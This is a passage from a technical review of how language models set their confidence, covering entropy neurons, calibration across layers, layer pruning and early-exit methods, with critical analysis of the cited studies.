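They proposed that entropy neurons work through the final normalisation, which divides the residual stream by its standard deviation. In the kettle example, suppose a neuron adds a component that is √3 times as long as the existing vector and at right angles to it, in a direction that the unembedding maps to zero, so that it adds nothing to the logits. By Pythagoras, the new vector is $\sqrt{1+3} = 2$ times as long as the old one. Normalisation returns it to the standard length, which halves the original part and therefore halves the logits, from 4, 2 and 1 to 2, 1 and 0.5. As before, this lowers the probability of "stove" from 0.84 to 0.63 and leaves the ranking unchanged.

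More generally, a component $r$ times as long as the original vector divides every logit by $\sqrt{1+r^2}$. A component half as long as the original would lower the probability of "stove" only to 0.81, so a neuron needs a large output to make much difference. This may be why entropy neurons have such large weights. A neuron that usually writes a large ignored component can also raise confidence by writing less.

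For simplicity, the example assumes that the new component has no direct effect on the logits and that each vector's components average zero, so subtracting the mean changes nothing. It also leaves out the learned shift that GPT-2 adds after dividing by the standard deviation. The shift's contribution to the logits stays the same size when the rest shrinks, so a close ranking could change. In GPT-2 this contribution tends to favour common tokens, so a smaller scale should move the output towards them as well as flatten it. That may help to explain why the entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small strongly affect how far the output is from the overall token frequencies. Stolfo and colleagues also describe token-frequency neurons, which change this distance directly by raising or lowering each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency.

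### The directions that the unembedding nearly ignores

It is surprising that such directions exist at all. GPT-2 Small's unembedding maps 768 numbers to 50,257 logits, so it has ample room to make use of every direction in the stream. To see whether it does, Stolfo and colleagues applied singular value decomposition, which writes the matrix as

$$W_U = U \Sigma V^{\top}$$

The columns of $V$ are orthogonal directions in the residual stream, and the singular values in $\Sigma$ are the factors by which the unembedding scales them. In GPT-2 Small, the singular values drop sharply to almost zero at around the 755th of the 768 directions. About a dozen directions therefore have almost no effect on the logits. They form an effective null space, and the entropy neurons write almost entirely into it.

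The size of this null space may depend on training. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia 160M that differed only in whether training used dropout, which randomly sets some of the numbers in the stream to zero. The version with dropout had lower singular values, especially among the ten or so smallest. They suggest that dropout encourages a model to store information redundantly, which leaves some directions unused. The comparison covers only one pair of small models and concerns the null space rather than the neurons that use it.

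### Freezing the normalisation scale

The geometry shows that entropy neurons could work through normalisation, but not how much of their effect it accounts for. To measure this, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its average over a sample of text, a method called mean ablation. They calculated the resulting change in loss twice, first with normalisation working as usual and then with its divisor frozen at the original value. The first calculation gives the neuron's total effect (TE) and the second its direct effect (DE) on the logits. The share that passes through the normalisation scale is

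$$1 - \frac{\text{DE}}{\text{TE}}$$

If ablation changes the loss by 0.10 normally but by only 0.02 with the divisor frozen, the share is 80%.

On 25,600 tokens of web text, freezing the normalisation divisor greatly reduced the effects of six entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. The neurons that wrote most into the null space also depended most on normalisation for their effects. Normalisation accounted for about 80% of the effect of entropy neurons on the loss in GPT-2 Small, Phi-2 (a 2.7-billion-parameter model from Microsoft) and LLaMA2 7B. In Pythia and Gemma 2B it accounted for only 30 to 40%, so entropy neurons in those models must affect the loss largely by other means. The study also included GPT-2 Medium, but no model above 7 billion parameters.

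Removing normalisation also tests this mechanism, because these neurons should lose most of their influence without a divisor. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) ablated the three strongest such neurons in versions of GPT-2 Medium with and without normalisation. The results supported the proposed mechanism, but the neurons did not fully explain why models without normalisation were overconfident. After ablation, the versions had the same entropy, but their losses still differed by about 0.06, or 2%.

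### Why a model would lower its own confidence

Training rewards a model for giving the actual next token a high probability, so neurons that reduce the top probability may seem counterproductive. The kettle example shows why they can help. The loss on a token is $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave it. Halving the logits has the following effect:

| Actual next token | Loss before | Loss after | Change |
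|---|---|---|---|
| stove | 0.25 bits | 0.67 bits | +0.42 |
| table | 3.13 bits | 2.11 bits | −1.02 |
| floor | 4.57 bits | 2.83 bits | −1.74 |

Halving the logits raises the loss slightly when the top token is right and lowers it much more when the top token is wrong. If "stove" were the top token and "floor" the only alternative, halving would lower the average loss whenever "stove" was right less than about 80% of the time.

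One of the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small lowers the model's confidence. Stolfo and colleagues reset the neuron's activation to its average whenever it rose above that level. Loss fell slightly on tokens the model already predicted well, but rose on tokens where the model had been confidently wrong. In one text, GPT-2 wrongly predicted "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron's high activation at that point limited the loss. Resetting the strongest entropy neuron in LLaMA2 7B also lowered entropy, improved correct predictions and worsened incorrect ones.

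For a more detailed case study, the researchers repeated each 100-token passage once to make a sequence of 200. In the second half, GPT-2 Small can use induction heads to copy what came next the first time, so its loss and entropy fall sharply. The activations of four of the six entropy neurons also changed substantially. When the researchers limited the same strong neuron to its average activation from the first half, entropy in the second half fell by up to a further 70%. The neuron had therefore been keeping the model from becoming more confident in the copied tokens. Entropy is already low in repeated text, though, so a large percentage change can be a small number of bits.

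The effect was weaker in natural text that repeated a six-token phrase, where limiting the neuron lowered entropy by up to 20%. Limiting two other entropy neurons on the artificial text slightly raised entropy, so not all of these neurons lower confidence.

To find out what activates the strong neuron, Stolfo and colleagues disabled induction heads by forcing them to attend only to the first token. Disabling one head in the sixth layer considerably reduced the neuron's activation, and disabling two more as well brought it close to its level in the first half. So the heads that make the model confident in a copied token also help activate a neuron that moderates this confidence.

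### Calibration error from layer to layer

Entropy neurons act in the last layer, but calibration can change earlier. Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025), in *Calibration Across Layers*, measured calibration at every layer of Phi-2, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They gave the models about 14,000 MMLU questions from four subject groups, with the options shuffled, and asked for the letter of the correct option. They used the logit lens to read the leading option's probability at each layer and compared it with how often that option was right. They calculated both ECE and the maximum calibration error, which is the largest difference between confidence and accuracy in any bin.

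All four models have 32 layers, which Joshi and colleagues number from 0 to 31. The table shows where accuracy and ECE changed.

| Model | Accuracy starts to rise | Accuracy levels off | ECE rises | ECE falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 22 | 25–26 | 26–28 | 29–31 |
| Llama-3-8B | 15 | 17 | 25–28 | 28–31 |
| Mistral-7B | 16–17 | 24 | 24–28 | 28–31 |
| Llama-2-7B | 24 | 27 | 25–27 | 28–31 |

Joshi and colleagues interpret this as three phases, in which the model selects an answer, becomes overconfident in it, and then reduces its confidence. They call the last a confidence correction phase. ECE counts underconfidence and overconfidence alike, so it can't show on its own that confidence falls. But in Phi-2, plots of confidence against accuracy show that overconfidence shrinks over the last few layers. Since accuracy hardly changes there, confidence must be falling.

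The phases do not occur in this order consistently across models. In Llama-3-8B, accuracy levels off eight layers before ECE begins to rise, so the overconfidence does not follow directly from the choice of an answer. In Llama-2-7B, ECE rises while accuracy is still improving. The changes in ECE occur at similar layers in all four models, even though the models reach their answers at very different depths. This suggests that the correction depends more on distance from the output than on when the model reaches its answer. Stable average accuracy also doesn't prove that individual answers are settled, because newly correct answers can offset newly wrong ones.

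The overconfidence at layer 28 may also be an artifact of the logit lens, which gives a prediction there that the model never produces. The last three layers may have learned to reduce large logits that earlier layers reliably produce, as a normal part of computing the output. The overconfidence would then exist only in the lens's readout. A tuned lens would not settle the question, because it is trained to match the final output, which would remove much of the apparent overconfidence.

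The pattern was clearest on MMLU. On four other datasets, Phi-2's accuracy kept improving until about layer 28, so changes in calibration were hard to separate from changes in accuracy. ECE was noisy on tests of grammar and of cause and effect, but improved steadily on film reviews. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, confidence was generally too low, especially in earlier layers. Most of the evidence for a correction phase therefore comes from MMLU's exam questions.

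### Null space or calibration direction

Joshi and colleagues also tested whether the effective null space contributes to calibration. They rebuilt Phi-2's unembedding without its smallest 5%, 10% or 15% of singular values. Accuracy stayed largely the same, and ECE rose slightly at some layers and fell slightly at others. They conclude that the null space plays only a supporting role.

However, this test can't measure how much entropy neurons contribute. Normalisation comes before the unembedding, so anything the neurons write into the null space still lengthens the vector, which increases the normalisation divisor and shrinks the logits. Removing the smallest singular values eliminates the direct effect of those directions on the logits, which is the condition the proposed mechanism requires. Testing the neurons' contribution would mean removing what they write from the residual stream,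 or freezing the divisor as Stolfo and colleagues did.

Joshi and colleagues then looked for a direction in the stream that affects calibration. In Phi-2, they took the change made by each of the last three layers, scaled each change to length one, and averaged them:

$$\hat{c} = \frac{1}{3}(c_{29} + c_{30} + c_{31}), \qquad c_i = \frac{A_i - A_{i-1}}{\|A_i - A_{i-1}\|}$$

Here $A_i$ is the residual stream after layer $i$. They added a small multiple of this calibration direction to the stream while the model ran:

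$$A_i' = A_i + \eta\,\hat{c}, \qquad \eta > 0$$

Adding the direction from layer 22 onwards lowered both ECE and maximum calibration error without reducing accuracy. A direction calculated from the humanities questions also worked on the other MMLU subjects and on TruthfulQA. The direction was not confined to the null space, so it must affect the logits directly as well as through the length of the vector. An appendix describes a different method, which identifies the direction using linear probes aligned with calibration error, so it is unclear exactly how the team obtained it.

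Better calibration doesn't show that the model itself uses this direction to control confidence. Adding almost any vector increases the norm of the residual stream, which shrinks the logits and reduces overconfidence. A random vector with the same norm would be a useful comparison. The TruthfulQA result is some evidence against this explanation, because shrinking the logits should worsen calibration where confidence is already too low.

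Alternatively, adding the direction may apply a small part of the last layers' update early. The direction is the average of what those layers add, so it includes all their effects, not just the effect on confidence. If the last layers' predictions are better calibrated, moving an earlier vector towards their output should improve calibration there too, whether the earlier predictions were overconfident or underconfident. Similar directions in the other three models gave no consistent improvement, although all three showed a correction phase, so the direction is weak evidence for a general mechanism.

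### Languages where an earlier layer is better calibrated

Calibration can peak before the last layer. In *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), Zhou, Zhang and colleagues tested eight model families on translated MMLU questions in 15 languages and reading questions in 122 languages and language variants. Calibration in English improved steadily with depth and was best at the last layer. For most other languages, it was best somewhat earlier, at layer 24 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 26 in Aya, a multilingual model from Cohere. Both models have 32 layers.

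At the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, ECE was 0.046 in English and averaged 0.231 in the other languages. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the last layers specialise in English output at the expense of confidence in other languages. They tried taking confidence from the best single layer, from the average of all layers whose ECE was lower than the last layer's, and from a set of layers chosen separately for each language. They chose the layers on one set of questions and tested them on another. The table shows results on the translated MMLU questions, including the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower Brier scores are better.

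| Source of confidence | Llama ECE | Llama Brier | Llama AUROC | Aya ECE | Aya Brier | Aya AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.224 | 0.230 | 0.64 | 0.244 | 0.305 | 0.68 |
| Best single layer | 0.143 | 0.228 | 0.71 | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.67 |
| Average of better layers | 0.118 | 0.202 | 0.74 | 0.131 | 0.238 | 0.69 |
| Layers chosen by language | 0.060 | 0.205 | 0.73 | 0.114 | 0.227 | 0.68 |

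The best single layer greatly reduces Llama's ECE but barely changes its Brier score. Some of the ECE values also look too high for the usual formula. In Bengali, Mistral answered only 0.1% of questions correctly, so its ECE should almost equal its average confidence. Its Brier score of 0.117 means that average can't exceed 0.34, but the reported ECE is 0.497. Weighting all ten bins equally, instead of by the number of answers in each, would give a value close to that. If the other ECE values were calculated the same way, a few unusual answers could have a large effect on them. The Brier score, which doesn't use bins, still improves clearly when several layers are averaged.

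Low confidence at the last layer may also reflect the format of the answer more than uncertainty about it. On Chinese questions with four options, Llama's average confidence in its answer was 0.232. If the options shared all the probability, the leading one would always have at least 0.25, so some probability must have gone to other tokens, which could be different ways of starting a reply.

Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern when Llama solved maths problems step by step in eight languages. They measured confidence as the gap between the top two probabilities, averaged over the generated tokens. In Bengali, ECE fell from 0.660 at the last layer to 0.016 at layer 23. But the model solved only 18% of the Bengali problems, so a layer that always gave a confidence of about 0.18 would do just as well. If confidence tends to rise with depth, it will match a low accuracy at an earlier layer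 than a high one. The results fit this explanation quite closely:

| Language | Accuracy | Layer with lowest ECE |
|---|---|---|
| English | 64% | 29 |
| German | 55% | 29 |
| Spanish | 55% | 29 |
| Russian | 53% | 30 |
| Japanese | 45% | 28 |
| French | 41% | 27 |
| Thai | 41% | 27 |
| Bengali | 18% | 23 |

In these maths problems, the best-calibrated layer may just be the one where average confidence happens to equal accuracy. This can't explain Llama's results on the multiple-choice questions, where its last layer was generally underconfident in other languages. The earlier layer also had a higher AUROC on those questions, meaning it separated right answers from wrong ones better. In Aya, AUROC was slightly lower at the best single layer than at the last one.

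### Whether confidence really rises and then falls

Both studies find that the last layers improve calibration in English, but they disagree about whether calibration gets worse first, perhaps partly because they measure different things. Joshi and colleagues use the probability of each layer's most probable option and check whether that option is correct. Zhou and colleagues use the probability that each layer gives to the model's final answer and check whether that answer is correct.

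Suppose layer 28 gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.3, and the model finally answers B. The first method records 0.6 for A, and the second records 0.3 for B. The second method can never record more than the probability of the leading token, so it can hide overconfidence in answers that the model does not finally give. The studies also used different versions of Llama and different prompts, with eight worked examples in one study and typically none in the other, so their results can disagree without either being wrong.

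A correction phase is harder to reconcile with the rising confidence that Lu and colleagues measured with HyperLens. If accuracy is constant and the model is already overconfident, calibration can improve only if confidence falls. But HyperLens measures the total probability of the top $K$ tokens, which is less sensitive to such a fall than the probability of the top token alone. Halving the kettle logits lowers the top probability from 0.84 to 0.63, but the total for the top two tokens only from 0.96 to 0.86. HyperLens also averages over every token in a reply, and most of those tokens don't involve choosing an option.

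The readout matters even more, because at a focal depth of 5, every HyperLens reading passes through the model's last five layers. In a 32-layer model, these include the layers where Joshi and colleagues found that calibration improved. If those layers reduce confidence, they reduce it in the reading at every depth, so no separate fall appears at the end. Rising HyperLens confidence is therefore compatible with a fall in the logit lens's top probability on exam questions.

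### What post-training changes

Instruction tuning can make a model more confident without changing its accuracy. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), a Llama model scored 82.2% on easy science questions both before and after tuning, but the entropy over the answer options fell. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) found that the entropy of the first generated token fell steadily during reinforcement learning, and most of the fall appeared to come from examples that earned high rewards.

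Some of this resembles a change in the scale of the logits. Developers can rescale the logits by dividing them by a number called the temperature, and a temperature below 1 makes the output more concentrated. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) compared instruction tuning with lowering the temperature to between 0.8 and 0.95. Both reduced entropy and increased the loss on the actual text. A weaker effect from entropy neurons could produce the same result, because less of the residual stream would lie in the null space and the logits would be larger.

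Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared entropy neurons before and after post-training in Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. In each version of a model, they selected the ten neurons with the lowest LogitVar from the quarter of last-layer neurons with the longest output vectors. Between 8 and 10 of these neurons were the same before and after post-training. A measure combining vector length and LogitVar changed by less than 2% on average for the shared neurons. Du and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons can't explain the difference in confidence between the base and post-trained models.

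Their evidence is too narrow for that conclusion because they compared only the neurons' output weights. A neuron's effect also depends on its activation, which post-training could change through the neuron's input weights or through any earlier layer. In the repeated-text experiment, the strongest entropy neuron's effect on confidence changed between the two halves of the text because its activation changed, even though its weights were the same. To rule out a role for entropy neurons, researchers would need to run both versions of a model on the same text, compare the neurons' activations, and test how much of the difference in confidence remains when the activations are made equal.

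## What deleting layers shows about where predictions are settled

We can also measure what a layer contributes to a prediction by deleting it and running the rest of the model. The logit lens is an extreme case, since it drops every layer after layer $l$. Layer pruning permanently removes some layers from a trained model but usually keeps the last one, so the model can still finish its computation. If a pruned model still answers correctly, the removed layers weren't necessary for choosing those answers, though they may have affected the model's confidence in them.

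### Choosing and removing a block

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, pruned seven models with between 2.7 and 70 billion parameters: three sizes of Llama-2, two of Qwen, Mistral-7B and Phi-2. They expected deletion to do little harm because each layer only adds to the residual stream. The final vector of a model with $L$ layers is therefore a sum:

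$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} F_l(h_l)$$

Removing one layer from an 80-layer model takes away only one term of the sum, but it also changes the terms that later layers add. If layer 40 is missing, layer 41 receives the vector that layer 40 would have received, so it adds something different, and the error passes on to every later layer. The damage should stay small only if layer 40 would hardly have changed the stream. Deep layers should also be safer to remove than shallow ones, because fewer layers come after them.

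To find a removable block of $n$ layers, Gromov and colleagues compare the stream entering the block with the stream leaving it, using the angular distance:

$$d(h_l, h_{l+n}) = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{h_l \cdot h_{l+n}}{\|h_l\|\,\|h_{l+n}\|}\right)$$

The distance is 0 for vectors that point the same way, 0.5 for vectors at right angles and 1 for opposite vectors. A cosine similarity of 0.9 gives a distance of 0.14. The researchers measure this distance at the last token of each text, the only position that can draw on the whole text, and average it over many texts. They then delete the block with the smallest distance and connect the layers on either side.

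The last, optional step is healing, a short period of retraining to repair the mismatch where the remaining layers were joined. Gromov and colleagues trained each pruned model for 5,000 steps on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text from the C4 dataset. They froze the original weights and trained only small matrices added to the MLPs.

In most models, the smallest distances were between deep layers, while blocks that included the last layer had the largest distances or close to it. The last layer should therefore stay, which suggested a simpler method that removes the layers just below it without measuring any distances. On Llama-2-70B, this method did badly without healing, but with healing it did nearly as well as the original method. Gromov and colleagues conclude that healing repairs the connection between the layers on either side of the gap and does not teach the model new knowledge.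 That seems plausible for knowledge, but healing also trains the next-token probabilities directly, so a healed model's confidence comes partly from the retraining.

A layer that turns the residual stream only slightly could still change which token ranks first. Angular distance weights all directions in the stream equally, but after the unembedding, changes along some directions affect the logits much more than changes along others.

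### Stable accuracy and rising loss

As Gromov and colleagues removed more layers, MMLU accuracy stayed almost flat and then fell abruptly to about 25%, the level expected from guessing. The fall came after they had removed about 45 to 55% of the layers in the Llama-2 models, 35% in Mistral-7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in the Qwen models. Accuracy on BoolQ followed a similar pattern. On MMLU, healing improved accuracy only modestly and delayed the collapse slightly, so most of the models' tolerance for losing layers did not depend on retraining.

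These results suggest that the logit lens can place the answer at too late a layer. In Joshi and colleagues' readings, Llama-2-7B's accuracy on MMLU rose only between layers 24 and 27. Any block of 13 layers in the second half of the model, about 40% of the total, would include all of these. If accuracy survives deleting such a block, the residual stream must already contain enough information to answer by somewhere near the middle, in a form that the remaining layers can use but the unembedding can't decode. The intact model may still use layers 24 to 27 to pick the letter, because deletion shows only that the model can answer without them.

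Without healing, the loss on web text rose fairly sharply to the level of random guessing at about the same point as accuracy collapsed. With healing, it rose slowly and steadily, with no jump at that point. In Llama-2-70B, this continued until at least 80% of the layers were gone. A healed model can therefore predict web text reasonably well after it has lost the ability to choose between A, B, C and D. Gromov and colleagues leave the reason open. Perhaps so few tokens in web text depend on this ability that losing it barely affects the average loss.

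Healing can also move the two measures in opposite directions. In Mistral-7B, shrinking the added matrices generally raised MMLU accuracy but worsened the loss on web text. For models that healing had harmed, Gromov and colleagues chose the matrix size with the best MMLU accuracy, which may make the MMLU results look slightly better.

Scores on two other benchmarks, GSM8K and HellaSwag, fell with any amount of pruning, at least in Llama-2-70B, the only model tested on them. GSM8K consists of maths word problems for schoolchildren, and in HellaSwag the model picks the most plausible of four endings to a passage. The deep layers might be needed for reasoning, or for any task in which the model writes many tokens before it answers. To distinguish these explanations, Gromov and colleagues had the model write out its reasoning on MMLU. Accuracy again held up under pruning, which they take as initial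 evidence that pruning harms reasoning rather than the writing of long answers. But the unpruned model scored only about 43% this way, compared with about 69% when it answered directly. The written reasoning wasn't helping much even before pruning, so damage to it might not have lowered the score.

### Whether the deleted layers set confidence

An MMLU score depends only on which letter has the highest probability. The loss depends on how much probability the model gives the actual next token. If deleting some layers only shrank the logits, as in the kettle example, the score would stay the same but the loss would change. Flat accuracy with rising loss could therefore mean that the deleted layers mostly adjusted the model's confidence in answers that earlier layers had already determined.

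This is an inference, because Gromov and colleagues measured neither confidence nor calibration. They also measured accuracy and loss on different texts, and the loss on web text would also rise if the pruned model ranked the wrong token first more often. A direct test would be to run the intact and pruned models on the same questions and compare the top-ranked token, its probability and the ECE. On web text, researchers could also rescale the pruned model's logits with a single temperature, which leaves the ranking unchanged. If this reversed most of the increase in loss, the damage was mainly to confidence. Researchers would have to make the comparison before healing the pruned model.

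HellaSwag's sensitivity fits the inference, even though it is a multiple-choice test. The usual scoring method compares the model's probabilities for whole endings, each of which is a product of many token probabilities. Small errors in the token probabilities can add up and change which ending scores highest.

Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, made part of the proposed comparison. They removed up to 16 attention blocks from each of five models with 32 or 36 layers, left the MLPs in place and did not heal the models afterward. Across eight datasets, removing eight attention blocks lowered accuracy by less than six percentage points in most cases. Calibration was less stable. On ARC Easy, a set of science questions, Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 81.5% to 80.6% after eight removals and to 78.1% after twelve, but its ECE tended to grow as more blocks were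 removed. Tropeano and colleagues suggest that small shifts in the logits changed the model's confidence without changing its answers.

On sentiment tests, however, the Qwen models' ECE improved with pruning. Tropeano and colleagues think confidence and accuracy may have fallen together, which would narrow the gap between them even though the model got worse. Stable accuracy can also be misleading. On one set of film reviews, Llama-2-7B scored 49.1% whether it had lost 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 attention blocks, close to the intact model's 49.4%. It was probably giving every review the same label.

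Attention blocks are only part of a layer, so these results don't carry over directly to whole-layer pruning. Tropeano and colleagues left the MLPs alone because earlier research had found that removing four of them cut Mistral's MMLU accuracy from over 60% to under 30%. That is hard to reconcile with the finding that Mistral-7B tolerates the loss of about a third of its layers, MLPs included. The difference may come from how the MLPs were removed. Deleting consecutive layers leaves a single mismatch, whereas deleting separate parts leaves several, which Gromov and colleagues expect to be more harmful.

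### Layers that are removable for one purpose

Pruning researchers also use "calibration" for the text sample and objective that determine which layers to remove, a sense unrelated to whether a model's probabilities match its accuracy. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* that the choice of sample and objective matters more than the search method.

Researchers removed seven or nine layers from three models of about 8 billion parameters, without further training afterwards, and compared seven methods of choosing which layers to remove. They ran the search with two objectives: keeping perplexity on C4 low, and preserving the model's preference for the right answers to commonsense questions. The perplexity objective mostly removed neighbouring layers from the middle and late parts of the network, while the question-answering objective removed more scattered ones.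 Changing the objective raised average perplexity by a factor of about 1.3 to 1,700. Changing the search method usually altered it by a factor of less than ten, but in one case by almost 900.

Changing the set-up altered average accuracy by at most 5.8 percentage points, compared with up to 7.5 for changing the search method. The data and the objective always changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The table shows Qwen3-8B with nine layers removed by the simplest search method, which scores each layer once. Accuracy is the average over six benchmarks, on which guessing would give about 38%.

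| Qwen3-8B | Average perplexity | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15.6 | 74.1% |
| Pruned to keep perplexity low | 32.4 | 54.7% |
| Pruned to preserve answers | 54,071 | 53.3% |

Spreading probability evenly over Qwen3's 151,936 tokens would give a perplexity of 151,936, so the model in the last row is nearly useless for predicting text. Yet it chooses between a few given answers about as well as the model in the row above. Its ranking of the whole vocabulary has almost certainly broken down, and not just its confidence. A benchmark score can therefore stay about the same when much more than confidence has changed, which weakens the inference from the MMLU results. Whether a layer can be removed also depends on which behaviour researchers want to preserve.

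### Deleting and swapping single layers

Deleting one layer at a time without retraining avoids the complications of healing. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) did this in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, testing four GPT-2 and four Pythia models on the Pile, a large mixed collection of text. They also swapped neighbouring layers, such as running layer 4 before layer 3. For each change, they measured the KL divergence from the original output, how often the top-ranked token stayed the same, and how much the entropy changed. The last two measures distinguish changes in the model's top choice from changes in its confidence.

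The models kept 72 to 95% of their original prediction accuracy when a layer was deleted or swapped with its neighbour, and the middle layers were especially tolerant of both changes. Swapping two middle layers did less damage than deleting one. If layer 4 relied heavily on layer 3's output, running them in the wrong order should have been harmful. Lad and colleagues therefore suggest that some neighbouring layers do work that can happen in either order.

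The first layer was the main exception. Without it, the models spread their probability over many tokens instead of concentrating it on one wrong token. Lad and colleagues regard this layer as an extension of the initial token vectors, so deleting it gives the rest of the network input unlike any it received in training. Belrose and colleagues also found that only the first layer was crucial, and that deleting any other single layer barely raised perplexity. Earlier experiments on image classifiers had similar results for networks with residual connections but not for networks without them, which supports the explanation that networks tolerate deletions because each layer adds to a shared stream.

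Swapping the last two layers also made the Pythia models' predictions very uncertain, but GPT-2's mostly stayed the same. Lad and colleagues suspect that GPT-2 is generally more robust to such changes because its training used dropout, which encourages redundancy, and because each of its layers has fewer parameters. They could not separate these two possible causes.

Results for single layers don't predict the effect of removing several. The remaining layers may compensate for one gap but not for ten, and each deletion also changes the input to the layers that would have to compensate. Kim and colleagues state this formally. If $\Delta(S)$ is the increase in loss from removing a set of layers $S$, then for two sets with no layers in common, in general,

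$$\Delta(S_1 \cup S_2) \neq \Delta(S_1) + \Delta(S_2)$$

### Four proposed stages of inference

Based on these and several other experiments, Lad and colleagues propose that models process text in four stages. The table summarises the stages and the evidence for each.

| Stage | Approximate depth | Proposed role | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detokenisation | First layers | Combine neighbouring tokens into words and names | Attention focuses on the previous five tokens; deleting the first layer is catastrophic |
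| Feature engineering | Up to about halfway | Build features from the context | Logit-lens predictions make little progress towards the final output |
| Prediction ensembling | From about halfway | Turn features into candidate next tokens | Logit-lens predictions start to approach the final output; "prediction neurons" become common |
| Residual sharpening | Last layers | Remove features that are no longer useful and adjust the final distribution | "Suppression neurons" outnumber prediction neurons |

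Prediction neurons strongly raise the logits of a few tokens, and suppression neurons strongly lower them. Prediction neurons appear around the middle of the network and are most common at about 85% of its depth. "Ensembling" is the idea that many neurons vote on the next token, so removing one rarely changes the result. To test this, Lad and colleagues trained linear probes on neuron activations in GPT-2 XL to predict whether the next token would end in "-ing". Probes that used several neurons did better than probes that used one, and sometimes better than the model itself. This shows that the neurons carry complementary information, but not that the model combines them as a vote, because the probes learned their own weights from labelled examples.

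The final stage relates most directly to confidence. In some Pythia models, the entropy of the logit lens's predictions rises in the last layers, which Lad and colleagues interpret as reducing overconfidence. This resembles the confidence correction phase that Joshi and colleagues described, and the same objection applies, that the overconfidence may exist only in the lens's readout. Higher entropy also doesn't necessarily mean that calibration improved.

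Deletion experiments support the four-stage account only in outline. Deleting the early layers or, in Pythia, the final ones harms the model more than deleting middle layers. The distinction between building features and forming predictions comes from the logit lens and the neuron counts. Lad and colleagues warn that the stages overlap, and that these averages over many tokens may hide how the model processes any particular token.

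### Late layers that refine the current prediction

If a model can lose a layer and still answer correctly, the layer might seem to be doing very little. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found that this is often wrong. They skipped one layer at a time in the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B and measured how much the contributions of later layers changed. If $\bar{h}$ is the stream after layer $s$ has been skipped, the relative change at a later layer $l$ is

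$$\frac{\|(h_{l+1} - h_l) - (\bar{h}_{l+1} - \bar{h}_l)\|}{\|h_{l+1} - h_l\|}$$

A value near zero means layer $l$ adds nearly the same vector with or without layer $s$. Skipping a layer in the first half greatly changed what later layers added, while skipping one in the second half had much less effect. But layers in the second half affected the model's output probabilities about as much as those in the first. The second-half layers seem to contribute to the prediction largely independently of each other, which would also explain why deleting them causes fewer errors in later layers.

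In another test, Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only at earlier positions in the text and measured the effect at later ones. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model had almost no effect on computation at later positions, except for a few layers at the very top. The logit lens's predictions began to converge on the final output at about the depth where this influence faded. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half mostly refines the probabilities for the current token and does not compute results for reuse elsewhere. They consider this wasteful because only the few most probable tokens matter in practice. The refinement may still be useful to anyone who uses the probabilities to measure confidence.

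The main results come from only ten GSM8K problems, and the measure of influence takes the largest change over all positions and prompts, so unusual cases can dominate it. The measure of the effect on the output is the distance between the two probability distributions, which grows both when the leading token changes and when its probability changes. It therefore can't show how much of the refinement concerns confidence alone.

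Results from Csordás and colleagues also make it harder to attribute the pruned model's lower GSM8K scores to lost reasoning steps. They compared maths problems of different difficulty and questions that require different numbers of steps, with 20 examples at each level. Use of the late layers did not increase on harder problems. Pruning might instead lower the scores by slightly distorting the probability of every token, because a single wrong number in a long solution can spoil the answer. Researchers could test this by finding the first wrong token in each of the pruned model's incorrect solutions and checking whether the intact model gave its top tokens nearly equal probabilities at that point.

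## Stopping early when an intermediate layer is confident

Pruning removes the same layers for every token, whereas early exit varies the number of layers by token. If an intermediate prediction is confident enough, the model outputs it and skips the remaining layers. This saves time only if many tokens exit early, and it leaves the generated text unchanged only if their predictions match those of the final layer. Early exit is therefore a practical test of whether intermediate confidence predicts the final output.

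### Setting a threshold on confidence

*Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (Schuster, Fisch and colleagues, 2022) introduced CALM, an early-exit method for Google's T5. T5 has one stack of layers that reads the prompt (the encoder) and another that writes the output (the decoder). CALM runs the whole encoder but can stop partway through the decoder, which had eight layers in the main experiments. After each decoder layer, it computes a confidence score between 0 and 1. If the score reaches a threshold $\lambda$, the decoder outputs that layer's top-ranked token. Otherwise it runs the next layer.

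The researchers tried three confidence scores. The first is the gap between the top two probabilities. The second is the cosine similarity between the vectors before and after the layer, on the theory that a prediction has settled once the vector stops changing. The third is the output of a small linear classifier trained to predict whether the layer's top token matches the final one.

Suppose an eight-layer decoder has to continue "The kettle is on the", and uses the gap as its score.

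| Layer | Leading token | Runner-up | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | table (0.35) | stove (0.30) | 0.05 |
| 2 | stove (0.48) | table (0.30) | 0.18 |
| 3 | stove (0.74) | table (0.15) | 0.59 |
| 4 to 8 | stove (0.84) | table (0.11) | 0.73 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the decoder outputs "stove" at layer 3 and skips five layers. With a threshold of 0.8, no layer qualifies, so it runs all eight and still outputs "stove". With a threshold of 0.05, it stops at layer 1 and outputs "table".

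A wrong token also becomes part of the text that the model continues. When Schuster and colleagues replaced single tokens in generated summaries, replacements near the beginning did more damage than later ones. They therefore let the threshold fall as the output gets longer:

$$\lambda_t = 0.9\,\lambda + 0.1\,e^{-\tau t/N}$$

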